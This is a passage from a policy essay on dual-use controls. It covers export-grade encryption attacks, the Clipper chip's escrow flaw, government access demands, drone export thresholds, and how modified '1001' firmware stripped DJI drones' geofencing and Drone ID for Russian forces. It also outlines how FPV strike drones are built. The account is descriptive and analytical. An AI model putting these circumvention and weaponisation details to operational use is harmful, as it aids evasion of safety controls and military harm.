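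The third attack, DROWN, shows that up-to-date users could not always protect themselves. Some servers still supported SSLv2, which no modern browser used. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections, alters the encrypted secrets in them and sends the altered versions to a server that still runs SSLv2 with the same RSA key. The server encrypts its replies with export-grade keys. By trying all 2⁴⁰ possible keys for each reply, the attacker learns a little about the original secret. After about 40,000 connections to the SSLv2 server, the attacker can decrypt one of the 1,000 recordings. Aviram and colleagues did this in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing. Their scans found that 33 percent of HTTPS servers were vulnerable. This was about twice the share that supported SSLv2 themselves, because companies often used the same key on a web server and an old mail server.

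The export rules were not the only cause of these weaknesses. FREAK also depended on a programming error and Logjam on a badly designed signature, and all three attacks depended on operators who had ignored a known weakness for years. The standard that governs secure connections had dropped export-grade options in 2006. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) nevertheless blames the regulations for weakening the design so much that they harmed people using modern encryption. That seems fair, since without the rules there would have been no export-grade options to leave switched on. The harm is harder to establish, because the figures count exposed servers, not victims, and the DROWN researchers knew of no criminal or spy who had used the attack before they published.

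### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to go into telephones and other devices and encrypt with a secret cipher called Skipjack. Searching Skipjack's 80-bit keys would take about 17 million times as long as searching those of DES. Officials argued that the public needed better encryption than DES, but that court-ordered wiretaps would stop working if strong encryption spread without any provision for access. They said Clipper would protect people from everyone except police with legal authority, who would have no more power than before.

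The Clipper chip used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key. Every chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would hold one part and the Treasury the other, and neither was useful alone. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key, the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a warrant could read the serial number, get the two parts of the permanent key from the agencies and decrypt the call. A receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was correct, so a caller could not leave the block out.

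In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and found that the checksum was too short, a flaw he described in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The checksum had only 16 bits, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks on his own device until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average, and send that block in place of the real one. The recipient's chip would decrypt the message, but the police would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. The search was too slow for telephone calls, because each new call key needed a new search, but a criminal could have used this method to encrypt email with the government's strong cipher without giving the government access.

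Clipper would probably have failed even if Blaze had not found a flaw in it. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose key the US government held, and software companies could not build Clipper's cipher into their programs because it was secret. The law did not require anyone to use Clipper, so a careful criminal could buy something else. The government hoped that its own purchases would make Clipper the standard, and that most criminals would use whatever was standard. That hope was reasonable, given how few people installed PGP, but the only significant buyer of Clipper telephones was the Justice Department. By 1996 the administration had moved on to key recovery, in which companies would have had a larger role.

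### Demands for access since Clipper

The FBI and the British government renewed this demand in the 2010s, as phones and messaging services began to encrypt by default. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Diffie, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Many modern systems delete the key to a conversation as soon as it ends, so that anyone who breaks in later cannot read old messages. A system built for government access would have to keep that key, or another way in, and whoever held it would become a target. The paper cites the case of Vodafone's Greek network, where unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister. Access would also make systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain flaws like the one in Clipper. A company that gave access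 to one government would find it hard to refuse others.

These are strong arguments against a general requirement, but they do not show how large the added risk would be, or that it would always outweigh the value to the police. The governments had not proposed a particular design, so there was none to test.

The most prominent demand in 2026 is Britain's order to Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting that keeps most keys only on the user's devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can hand over data when the law requires, so an ordinary iCloud account already resembles escrow with Apple as the agent. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew the setting in Britain in February 2025 after receiving such a notice, according to *UK court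 confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026).

The American government, which had once promoted Clipper, objected. In August 2025 its director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported a new order, which observers believe covers only users in Britain, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). On November 19, 2026, Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that a notice exists, which the government had refused to do for almost two years. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

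A government spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home or car, and that the online world is no different. A judge can issue a warrant in either case, but police can break down one door without weakening any others, whereas Apple would have to keep a way into every account in case a judge authorised access to one.

### Who bore the cost

Export-grade keys at first harmed foreigners, who got weaker protection, and the American companies that lost foreign customers. After 2000 they put at risk anyone whose browser connected to a server that still accepted them. That included Americans, who had been free to use 128-bit encryption from the start, and the NSA, whose website was among those exposed. The weakness spread because both ends of a connection have to use the same method. A server with foreign visitors had to support the weak keys alongside the strong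 ones, and an attacker could then force any visitor's connection to use the weak ones. An AI model sold in a safeguarded version and a less restricted one does not pose this particular danger, because neither version has to operate within the other's limits.

Export-grade keys had a legal purpose on the web for about five years, from SSLv2 in 1995 to the rule of January 2000. Fifteen years after that rule, more than a quarter of HTTPS servers still accepted them. In the inequality for judging a control, the cost *c* therefore continued after the control ended at time *T*. The government could repeal the limit in a day, but millions of server operators had to disable the weak keys themselves, and most had no reason to look for them until somebody published an attack. Apple's withdrawal of a feature in Britain is much easier to undo. British users have less protection while the order stands,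 but the feature still works elsewhere, and Apple could restore it in Britain if the tribunal strikes the order down.

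## Endurance and range limits in drone export rules

Export officials used key length to define dangerous encryption, but for drones they use several measurements, mainly range, flight time and payload. An international agreement on missiles covers the largest drones. Smaller civilian drones fall under entry 9A012 on both the American and Chinese control lists.

### The missile regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a 1987 agreement, now among 35 countries, to restrict exports of missiles and related technology. It treats large drones as missiles, since either can carry a warhead to a distant target. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) places a drone in Category I, the most sensitive class, if it can carry a payload of at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members have agreed to refuse almost all exports of such drones. A drone that can fly 300 km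 only with a lighter load falls into Category II, and governments decide on its export case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The definitions of range and payload make it hard for a manufacturer to avoid the controls by quoting low figures. Range is the one-way distance a drone can fly with full tanks, at its most fuel-efficient speed and in still air, even if its radio link covers a much shorter distance. Payload is everything on board that does not keep the aircraft flying, including bombs and cameras. Officials also have to consider that an operator can carry less fuel and more cargo. A drone sold to carry 350 kg for 800 km might be able to carry 500 kg for 400 km, which would put it in Category I.

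Payload doesn't matter in Category II because even a light drone could carry chemical or biological weapons. The handbook chapter *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* explains that these weapons, unlike nuclear warheads, have no substantial minimum weight. Presumably for the same reason, American missile controls also cover drones that can spray from a tank of more than 20 litres, however short their range, which includes some crop sprayers.

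The United States has gradually stopped applying the strictest export limits to its own large drones. In July 2020 it began to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. ThePrint reports that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, large American military drones.

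### Testing a Mavic 3 against the lists

Entry 9A012 comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) gives the full American text as it stood in January 2026. The entry covered civilian drones designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's unaided sight, if they could also do one of the following:

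- stay in the air for an hour or more, or
- stay in the air for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots) or more.

The Mavic 3 is a folding camera drone from the Chinese company DJI. Photographers and surveyors use it, and so do soldiers in Ukraine. DJI lists its maximum flight time as 46 minutes in still air at sea level, the same conditions the entry specifies. It can withstand winds of 12 metres per second, or 43.2 km/h. DJI does not publish a payload for this model, but the closely related Mavic 3 Enterprise weighs 915 g and can take off at up to 1,050 g, according to the United Nations' *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025), which leaves about 135 g for attachments.

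| Test | Threshold | Mavic 3 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9A012: flight beyond sight | Designed for it | Video link of up to 15 km | Yes |
| 9A012: longer endurance | 60 minutes | 46 minutes | No |
| 9A012: shorter endurance | 30 minutes | 46 minutes | Yes |
| 9A012: gusts (with shorter endurance) | 46.3 km/h | 43.2 km/h | No |
| MTCR: range | 300 km | 30 km | No |
| MTCR Category I: payload | 500 kg | About 0.135 kg | No |

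On its published figures, the Mavic 3 was not on the list. Its range is a tenth of the missile regime's limit, and its spare payload would have to be about 3,700 times greater to reach the regime's figure. It comes much closer to 9A012, where its wind rating is 3.1 km/h below the threshold. Even that margin is uncertain, because DJI's rating covers wind in general, while the entry specifies gusts. A drone that can fly in a steady wind of 43 km/h may well be able to fly in a brief gust of 47 km/h, but only a test could show whether the Mavic can.

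Specialists disagree about how many other drones the entry caught. The law firm Steptoe writes that it caught most commercially available ones. *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*, from the newsletter chinatechbite (2026), cites a Chinese analysis that found the same thresholds generally miss the Mavic 3 Pro, the Air 3 and even two of DJI's large industrial models, the Matrice 350 RTK and Matrice 400. The wording of the rule supports the newsletter, because it required "all of the following", meaning both the endurance and the gust performance. Steptoe's claim would be true if endurance alone were enough, since most commercial drones can now fly for more than 30 minutes. WSGR, another law firm, notes that when the Bureau rewrote the entry in August 2026, it brought in drones that had not met the old criteria. There would have been few of those if the old entry had already caught nearly everything.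 The old entry did catch every beyond-sight drone that could fly for an hour, regardless of gust performance, but these are mostly specialised machines.

### The American relaxations of 2026

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make it easier to export American civil drones to friendly countries. The Bureau's January 2026 rule let companies send drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence. Previously only Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom had been exempt. The rule also let close partners buy many drones with a range of 300 km or more, and large crop-spraying drones, under a licence exception that requires notice and reporting. Drones that could carry 500 kg for 300 km still needed a licence.

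The Bureau justified the change for the smaller drones by their "broad foreign availability" and admitted that its controls had not kept pace with the market. It expected about 30 fewer licence applications a year, a tiny number for a worldwide industry, which suggests that the paperwork itself was not a great burden. However, the figure leaves out foreign customers who never asked an American company for a quote. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) mentions the concern that licensing had encouraged buyers to buy from America's competitors.

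On August 13, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped the gust test and raised the endurance limit for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Most civilian drones below that limit can now be exported without a licence, except to a few destinations such as Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Foreign availability was again a central reason. In *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*, Fox (2026) summarises the Bureau's reasoning that drones performing at the old thresholds were readily available around the world. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) reports that the Bureau also said universities openly teach how to build drones that fly for an hour or more, and that open-source communities share the designs. This is a good argument for abandoning the old limits but a weaker one for choosing three hours,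 because knowing how to build a long-endurance drone is not the same as being able to buy one in quantity.

The Bureau kept several controls that apply regardless of endurance. A drone with a range of 300 km or more is still subject to missile controls. A short-endurance drone still needs a licence for most countries if it carries certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or precise navigation instruments. Otherwise a foreign army could buy a cheap drone just to remove its expensive thermal camera. Drones designed for military use also remain under stricter rules. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, whether a drone falls under these rules depends on what the designer intended, and a single feature added for a military customer and absent from civilian versions is enough to require a review.

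The August rule also tightened one control. It added to 9A012 American drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight but fell short of the old thresholds. The Bureau also made everything in the entry with an endurance below three hours subject to the military end-use rule that covers some carbon fibre. The January 2000 encryption rule made a similar change when it replaced limits on key length with closer scrutiny of government buyers.

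### China's rules

American export rules have little bearing on the Mavic, which comes from China. Chinese controls matter more for small drones generally, because China makes so many of them and their parts.

In July 2023 China announced controls on some consumer drones and banned exports of all the others for military purposes, according to TMTPost's *China Announces Export Control on Drone*. The consumer controls were due to last two years, according to The News International's *China to adjust drone export controls*. The government lifted them early, on September 1, 2024, and at the same time tightened controls on components with military uses. Caixin's *China Adds Drone Components With Military Applications to Export Blacklist* (2024) lists infrared imaging gear, radars that can map the ground, lasers for marking targets, and instruments that track a drone's motion without satellite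 signals.

China's list now uses the same endurance and gust thresholds as the old American entry, and a separate entry covers drones with a range of 300 km or large spraying tanks. It also includes engines of more than 16 kilowatts and radio equipment that reaches beyond 50 km or lets one station control more than ten aircraft. Ordinary batteries, small motors and standard cameras are not on it. (Trade in these and in chips is a separate problem.)

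Unlisted drones are still subject to an end-use control. Since September 2024, China has banned exports of unlisted civilian drones for military purposes, terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction (Fan, 2024, *New guidelines set out for drone equipment exports*). The ban applies if the exporter knows or should know of such a use. As written, it is broader than the American rule, which covers military users in only a few countries. It is almost the only Chinese export control that applies to a Mavic 3, and it depends on what a seller can find out about customers who may be buying through a shop or distributor.

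On August 5, 2026, China tightened export controls on drones, key components and related technology going to the United States. The new rule, Announcement No. 34, covers only items already on the control list. Officials now review each of these exports strictly and case by case, and exporters can no longer use simplified licensing, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation. Wu and Leung (2026) report that the measure was one of several responses to recent American restrictions, which seems to better explain why it singles out one country.

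The announcement is not a ban, and it does not cover ordinary consumer drones going to civilian users. In *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*, McNabb (2026) expects slower deliveries more than immediate shortages, with small American manufacturers worst affected because they have fewer other suppliers. Because an American drone maker may need a Chinese engine or sensor, a control list written to keep equipment from armies can also put pressure on a trading partner.

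### American import limits

The best-known American restriction on Chinese drones applies to imports and sales rather than exports. On December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made drones and their key components to its Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk. New models on the list generally cannot get the authorisation required for import and sale. The FCC set no threshold for endurance, range or payload, so the listing covers DJI's small Mini drones as well as industrial aircraft.

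The listing blocks future models, but Americans can generally still buy and fly models that the FCC had already authorised. In February 2026, DJI asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision. On the day of the August export rule, the president announced tariffs of 100 percent on imported drones that weigh more than 25 kg at take-off or carry thermal imagers, and 25 percent on most others. Rates are lower for drones from some allied countries.

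Import limits and export controls have almost opposite purposes. The FCC was worried about the data foreign drones might collect in American skies, foreign control of their software, and dependence on foreign suppliers. An export control is meant to keep a capability from somebody abroad. Banning new Mavics from American shops doesn't stop a foreign army from buying them, or an American criminal from buying an older model. The FCC listing's results are therefore little evidence about whether governments can keep drones from people who would misuse them.

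Some drones fall under both Chinese export controls and American FCC rules. A new Chinese model that can fly for two hours needs a Chinese export licence and would also struggle to get FCC authorisation. A new Mavic that performs like the old model would face only the FCC restriction.

### What thresholds can and cannot stop

Thresholds work best for large, long-range systems such as the MQ-9. Few companies make these systems, most buyers are governments, and they aren't sold through online shops. The missile regime did lead the United States to refuse or delay sales. Before it changed its interpretation of the regime, the United Arab Emirates and some eastern European countries had struggled to get the best American drones. These countries may still have bought drones from other suppliers. The Washington Institute (2025), which supported the change, describes an increasingly crowded arms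 market, so some of them probably could.

Small drones are a much harder case because a threshold applies to one aircraft at a time. About 3,700 Mavics could together lift as much as a single drone at the Category I limit, but none of them would be on the control list. An army that wants to watch a front line needs many cameras in the air and gains little from a drone that can fly 300 km. Endurance is an even worse guide to danger for a drone that carries an explosive, since it only has to fly one way.

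Only an end-use control can distinguish military buyers from civilian ones; lower thresholds cannot. A gust limit of 43 km/h would have covered the Mavic 3, but it would have restricted wedding photographers as well as soldiers, because both use the same aircraft. A manufacturer could also avoid the limit by certifying the drone for slightly less wind.

There is still a good case for keeping the higher limits. An exporter can compare a specification sheet with a list in an afternoon, without guessing what a customer intends. Higher limits also burden fewer people. A company that buys a drone with a range of 300 km can usually wait for a licence, while a farmer or a hobbyist often cannot. Some of the dangers the limits address have not changed. A long-range drone with a small load could still deliver a biological weapon, and a good thermal camera is still useful to an army once removed from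 a drone.

CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* disputes this for the largest drones. It argues that the United States should spread more capable drones and missiles to selected partners, and that the presumption of denial stands in the way. A country that accepted this argument could still refuse such weapons to everyone else, but it would be relying on its judgement of each buyer. The Washington Institute noted that the 2025 change came without clear principles on who could buy what.

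In the inequality for judging a control, the lag *L* is close to zero for an American drone that performs like a Mavic, since foreign customers can buy the Mavic itself. Controlling the American drone then prevents almost no harm, however dangerous it is. For a large military drone or an advanced sensor, *L* may be years. Regulators should therefore usually raise an outdated threshold, as the Bureau did in August, rather than abolish the list. They also have to do this promptly, but the Bureau acted only after ordinary products had passed its limits and the president had ordered a review.

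## DJI's sales halt and software limits in the war in Ukraine

DJI's Mavic 3 drone fell below the thresholds on the export control lists, so when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, DJI was best placed to keep it from the two armies. The company chooses its dealers and writes its drones' firmware, the built-in software that controls what they can do. DJI tried to use its control over sales, and its firmware already limited where and how high its drones could fly.

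DJI had an unusually strong position in the drone market. Its first Phantom, a $629 quadcopter, could fly for only 15 minutes and no more than 300 metres from the pilot. But the autopilot did most of the flying, and buyers could take pictures that had previously required a helicopter (Hambling, 2025). DJI put its early profits into research and into making more of the drone itself. By 2021 it had about 94 percent of the consumer market (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023, *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*). Armies have found DJI's Mavic hard to replace. *Ukraine unveils new Mavic alternative, but Chinese dependence persists* (Laichter, 2026) reports that when the Ukrainian company Vyriy presented an alternative in September 2026, it compared the drone's range with the Mavic's, and Ukraine still depended on Chinese products.

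DJI was still an imperfect chokepoint. It could refuse to supply a dealer, but it had much less control over the dealer's customers.

### The halt of April 2022

In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked DJI to stop doing business in Russia and to block every DJI product bought and activated in Russia, Syria or Lebanon. DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine’s request to block Russians* (2022) prints his letter and the company's answer. DJI said it could not tell who or where its users were unless they chose to send it their data. It offered to make all of Ukraine a no-fly zone if the government formally asked, but warned that the block would apply to every DJI drone there. A pilot could also avoid the block by not updating the drone's map online. Ukraine's army used DJI drones too, so it had little to gain from the offer.

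On April 26, 2022, DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its compliance with the laws of "various jurisdictions" (DJI, 2022). The company said that it "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm" and was not making a statement about any country (Gordon, 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). Because the suspension applied to both countries, DJI also stopped supplying Ukraine, which was under attack.

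The halt also covered dealers in other countries. DJI says its contracts barred them from selling to Russia or Ukraine, or for combat use. It told distributors to block sales of spare parts as well as drones, even to civilian customers in the two countries. These rules amounted to a private export control, more than a year before China's government banned exports of consumer drones for military purposes. But DJI could not inspect shipments at borders, and its main penalty was to drop a dealer. In April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a dealer in the United Arab Emirates, for exporting DJI products to Russia since the start of the war. DJI replied that it had ended the relationship in December 2022, about eight months after the halt.

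### How drones still reached Russia

Kazakhstan imported so few drones in 2021 that they did not appear in its trade statistics. In 2022 it imported nearly $5 million worth, almost all from China, and exported $1.23 million worth to Russia, according to OCCRP's *Kazakhstan Has Become a Pathway for the Supply of Russia’s War Machine* (2023). The two countries belong to a customs union, so goods cross their shared border without customs checks.

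One of the Kazakh importers, Aspan Arba, was founded in April 2022, the month of the halt. DJI told OCCRP that it began working with the company in May and did not renew the arrangement in 2023. Aspan Arba's owner, Ilya Golberg, also owned Nebesnaya Mekhanika, a Moscow firm that advertised itself as a leading DJI distributor in Russia. In 2022 Aspan Arba sent more than 500 drones to the Moscow firm, whose customers included groups that equip Russian troops. Aspan Arba had licences to import over 18,000 drones from DJI's Dutch subsidiary for $45 million. That is about nine times the value of all the drones Kazakhstan imported in 2022, so the company probably used only a small part of the licences. Even so, within weeks of telling its network not to supply Russia, DJI had taken on a dealer whose owner also owned a Russian distributor.

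Customs data in *Russia's Quadcopter Express* (Woods, 2023) show that small Russian firms with no record of importing drones suddenly began buying them in bulk. One bought from a company in Hong Kong, and a supplier in the United Arab Emirates shipped more than $2.9 million worth of DJI products. Most of these drones were not on any control list, so a middleman could often break DJI's rules without breaking an export law.

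Direct trade with China also continued. Nearly 70 Chinese exporters sold Russia 26 brands of drone, worth about $12 million, in roughly the first year of the war, according to a New York Times count reported in Ukrinform's *China sells $12M worth of drones to Russia since war began*. Belarusian companies sold Russia about 20,000 drones for $34 million up to June 2025, and the largest supplier was a hobby shop in Minsk (Pozirk's *Belarus companies sell 20,000 drones to Russia for $34 million*). The largest recorded flow was from Thailand, from which Russia imported $125 million worth of drones in the first eleven months of 2025, eight times as much as a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures reported by The Moscow Times (2026). The head of Thailand's customs department told Bloomberg that Thai law does not prohibit such exports, RBC-Ukraine reports.

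These figures include other brands and miss whatever people carried over the border in their luggage, but they show that the halt did not cut off supply. The halt may have briefly delayed supply. Woods told The Insider that after sanctions, Russian companies needed a few months to set up new supply lines. The halt probably also raised prices, because Russian buyers now had to pay middlemen. The Minsk hobby shop's profit rose nearly 27-fold in 2022, to $9.7 million, which suggests the markup was large.

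### Limits in the software

DJI's contracts had no effect on a drone that had already reached the front, but the drone's firmware still capped its height, speed and distance from the pilot. Since 2013 the firmware had also included geofencing, which compares the drone's position with a stored map of no-fly zones around places such as airports and prisons. A drone inside a zone would not take off. According to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*, a drone that flew up to the edge of a zone slowed down and hovered, and one that got inside landed by itself while the pilot could steer it only sideways. Owners with a good reason could ask DJI to unlock some zones.

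Another feature, Drone ID, made pilots traceable without restricting their flights. The drone broadcasts by radio its serial number, its own position and the pilot's position about every two-thirds of a second. DJI sold receivers called AeroScope to police forces and operators of sensitive sites. If a drone appeared over a runway, airport staff with a receiver could send someone to find the pilot.

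All of these functions run on the user's device, as the safeguards on an open-weight AI model do. DJI could change the firmware in later drones and offer updates for older ones, but it could not force owners to install them.

### Drone ID at the front

The location data that helps police find and possibly fine a drone pilot at an airport also helps enemy artillery target pilots at the front. C4ISRNET reported in October 2022 that Ukraine's government believed Russia was using AeroScope to find and kill drone pilots. Fedorov's letter said the Russians had brought receivers from Syria with a range of up to 50 km. A spokesman for the Ukrainian air-intelligence unit Karlson said Russian forces could locate its pilots and begin to target them within five or six minutes. Nobody has established how many pilots died this way. An instructor who worked with the army said casualties were high at first,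 but he blamed pilots' poor precautions.

DJI wrongly told Fedorov that nobody could turn off Drone ID broadcasts. Drone researchers had shown in 2018 that it was possible, and in May 2022 programmers released free software that did it. Ukrainian units began to use the software, but from about June they received new drones on which it did not work. Pilots with these drones could then be easier to find than pilots with older ones.

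DJI had also said that the signal was encrypted. DroneXL (2022) reports that the security researcher Kevin Finisterre proved in March 2022 that it was not, and DJI withdrew the claim. Schiller and colleagues then worked out the signal's format and built a receiver from cheap standard parts. A single message was enough to locate both drone and pilot. They also found that the drone did not check the pilot's position before broadcasting it, so a criminal could, with some effort, send the police a false location, while every pilot who used the system honestly was exposed.

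The researchers built their receiver to understand the signal, not for range, and it worked only up to about 10 metres, so their work does not show that soldiers could easily make a useful copy of AeroScope. The Russians did not need a copy if they had genuine receivers. Encryption would not have protected Ukrainian pilots from genuine receivers, because an AeroScope has to be able to read the signal. Newer DJI drones do encrypt Drone ID, and AeroScope needs an add-on module to read it, according to a sales paper by the security company Edgesource. Old receivers without the module probably cannot read the encrypted signal, but an enemy who obtained a receiver with the module could still find the pilot. The intruders who used the Greek phone network's wiretapping functions exploited the same kind of weakness.

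The same research team found 16 flaws in the drones and their remote controls. Some of them let an owner override the no-fly zones, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI*. The researchers told DJI about the flaws before publishing, and the company fixed them.

### The "1001" firmware

In July 2023 a group of Russian volunteers called Russian Hackers for the Front opened a Telegram channel. A few weeks later it presented "1001", a modified version of DJI's firmware for the Mavic 3. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the modified firmware turned off Drone ID, removed the no-fly zones and lifted the limits on height and distance. The drone could also fly without satellite navigation, which protected it from false GPS signals, and it accepted larger batteries. Nobody could restore the original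 firmware afterwards. The group later modified other DJI models, and by July 2025 its firmware had reached version 53.

After breaking DJI's controls, the group set up its own to restrict access to 1001. It did not let people download the firmware. A soldier had to take or send the drone to a service centre, where staff installed 1001 from a laptop that the group supplied and updated from its servers. Shakirov thinks the purpose was to keep 1001 from civilians and the Ukrainians. The restriction seems to have worked imperfectly, because there were occasional reports of leaked copies.

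The group claimed more than 90,000 modified drones and 400 service centres by August 2024. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of the Russian military, doubted the total, and DroneXL notes that nobody can check it independently. The claimed total rose to about 200,000 drones by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May.

Shakirov finds these figures plausible, because 500 drones a day is only one or two per centre. That shows the network could have handled that many drones, but not that it had them. At the average Belarusian price of $1,700, 200,000 drones would cost $340 million. The recorded shipments described above total far less up to early 2025, although they cover only some of the routes. The group may also have counted a drone again when it installed a new version. The true number could be well below 200,000 and still be large enough to matter at the front.

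Ukraine's best opportunity to interfere was the modifiers' dependence on central servers. In February 2024, its military intelligence service attacked the servers behind another Russian program for modified DJI drones, which Shakirov identifies as the COS Project. According to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024), the servers checked which users were friendly, so when they failed, the software treated everyone as an outsider and locked the Russians out. The agency has an interest in making the damage sound serious, and it also reported that Russian operators were switching to manual control.

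In July 2025 intruders broke into the servers that distribute the 1001 firmware, displayed a false message on the service centres' laptops and then shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The developers said that the firmware was intact but told the centres to disconnect their laptops as a precaution. At the installation rate the developers claimed, each day of the pause would have delayed 500 to 560 drones. The attack stopped new installations but apparently did not affect drones that already had the firmware, and soldiers could use other modification software during the pause.

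If the group had posted 1001 online, as Phil Zimmermann's supporters did with PGP, an attacker would have had no such target, but Ukrainian soldiers could have used the software too and DJI's engineers could have studied it freely.

### The end of no-fly zones in the United States

On January 13, 2025, DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States (DJI, 2025). Its app now shows zones based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. The app warns pilots who are near a zone, but they can keep flying. DJI had begun the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

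DJI mainly argued that aviation law makes the operator responsible for a flight. It had introduced geofencing when there were few rules for consumer drones, and in over a decade no regulator had required it. American law now required drones to broadcast their identity under a public standard called Remote ID, so the authorities had another way to catch offenders. Geofencing also interfered with lawful flights. A pilot could get instant permission to fly near an airport through an FAA-approved system and then have to wait for someone at DJI to review a second application. DJI says these delays were worst for public safety agencies on lifesaving work.

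DJI also said that geofencing had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. This is hard to accept, since geofencing can stop a drone from taking off. DJI had used it to ban flights in the Washington area in 2015, after one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds.

Hunterbrook Media criticised DJI for removing geofencing, a security feature, while the company faced a possible American ban. It pointed to an accident four days before the change, when a small DJI drone flying illegally over a wildfire in Los Angeles collided with a firefighting aircraft and seriously damaged it. But DJI was still enforcing its no-fly zones that day. The restriction over the fire was temporary, and a drone would have received it only if its owner had connected to the internet before the flight. The accident is better evidence that geofencing had gaps than that it was keeping aircraft safe.

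### Careless and determined users

People often say that limits of this kind stop careless users but not determined ones. The war supports the second half, with some qualifications. An ordinary soldier could not have written the 1001 firmware, which took skilled programmers, hundreds of service centres and a new version every couple of weeks. DJI closed the easy way to turn off Drone ID around June 2022, and 1001 appeared about thirteen months later. Closing it delayed users by at most that long, because other tools were already in use and a soldier could also avoid DJI's limits by flying a drone built from parts. A criminal without an army's support would have found modified firmware harder to get, so the limits may still have restrained people who were willing to break the law but had few resources.

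There is less evidence about careless users than one might expect. DJI reports no sign of increased risk in Europe after it removed the blocks there, but the company had a stake in that conclusion and only about a year of experience to base it on. Geofencing very likely prevented some flights by people who did not know the rules, though a warning can stop many of those flights too. An enforced block can also stop reckless pilots who would ignore a warning but cannot or will not modify the drone. Such pilots probably far outnumber those who would seek out illicit firmware. Nobody seems to have counted them, or the rescue flights that arrived late because DJI had not yet approved them.

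## Open-source autopilots and home-built drones in Ukraine

DJI could refuse to supply a dealer and limit its drones through their firmware, though both armies found ways around these controls. No company has such control over a drone assembled from separate parts. Well over a hundred Ukrainian firms build these drones, as do people in home workshops, often with flight software that anyone can download for free. By 2026, Ukraine and Russia were each making them by the million.

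### Inside an FPV drone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that the pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. The builder attaches four electric motors with propellers to a light frame, then adds a battery, a camera, and radios for commands and video. Hobbyists race the same kind of drone. In Ukraine, soldiers usually attach an explosive and fly the drone into its target.

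A quadcopter has no wings or tail to steady it, and no pilot could adjust four motors fast enough to keep it level. A small circuit board called the flight controller does this instead. Its sensors measure how fast the drone is rotating, and its software compares this with the rotation the pilot asked for. If the difference is *e*, the software changes the motor speeds in proportion to

*k*₁*e* + *k*₂∫*e* d*t* + *k*₃ d*e*/d*t*

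and repeats the calculation hundreds or thousands of times a second. The *k*₁ term responds to the present error. The *k*₂ term grows while an error persists, for example because the load is off-centre, and the *k*₃ term eases off the correction before the drone overshoots. Engineers worked out this method for steering ships in the 1920s, and any textbook on control explains it.

Betaflight, a program popular with drone racers, mostly does this and leaves the flying to the pilot. It is open-source, so anyone may read, use and change its code. ArduPilot, also open-source, is a full autopilot that can hold a position, fly a route of points on a map, and follow preset instructions if the radio link fails. Its volunteer and paid developers also support planes, helicopters, ground vehicles and submarines.

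### Why nobody can withdraw the software

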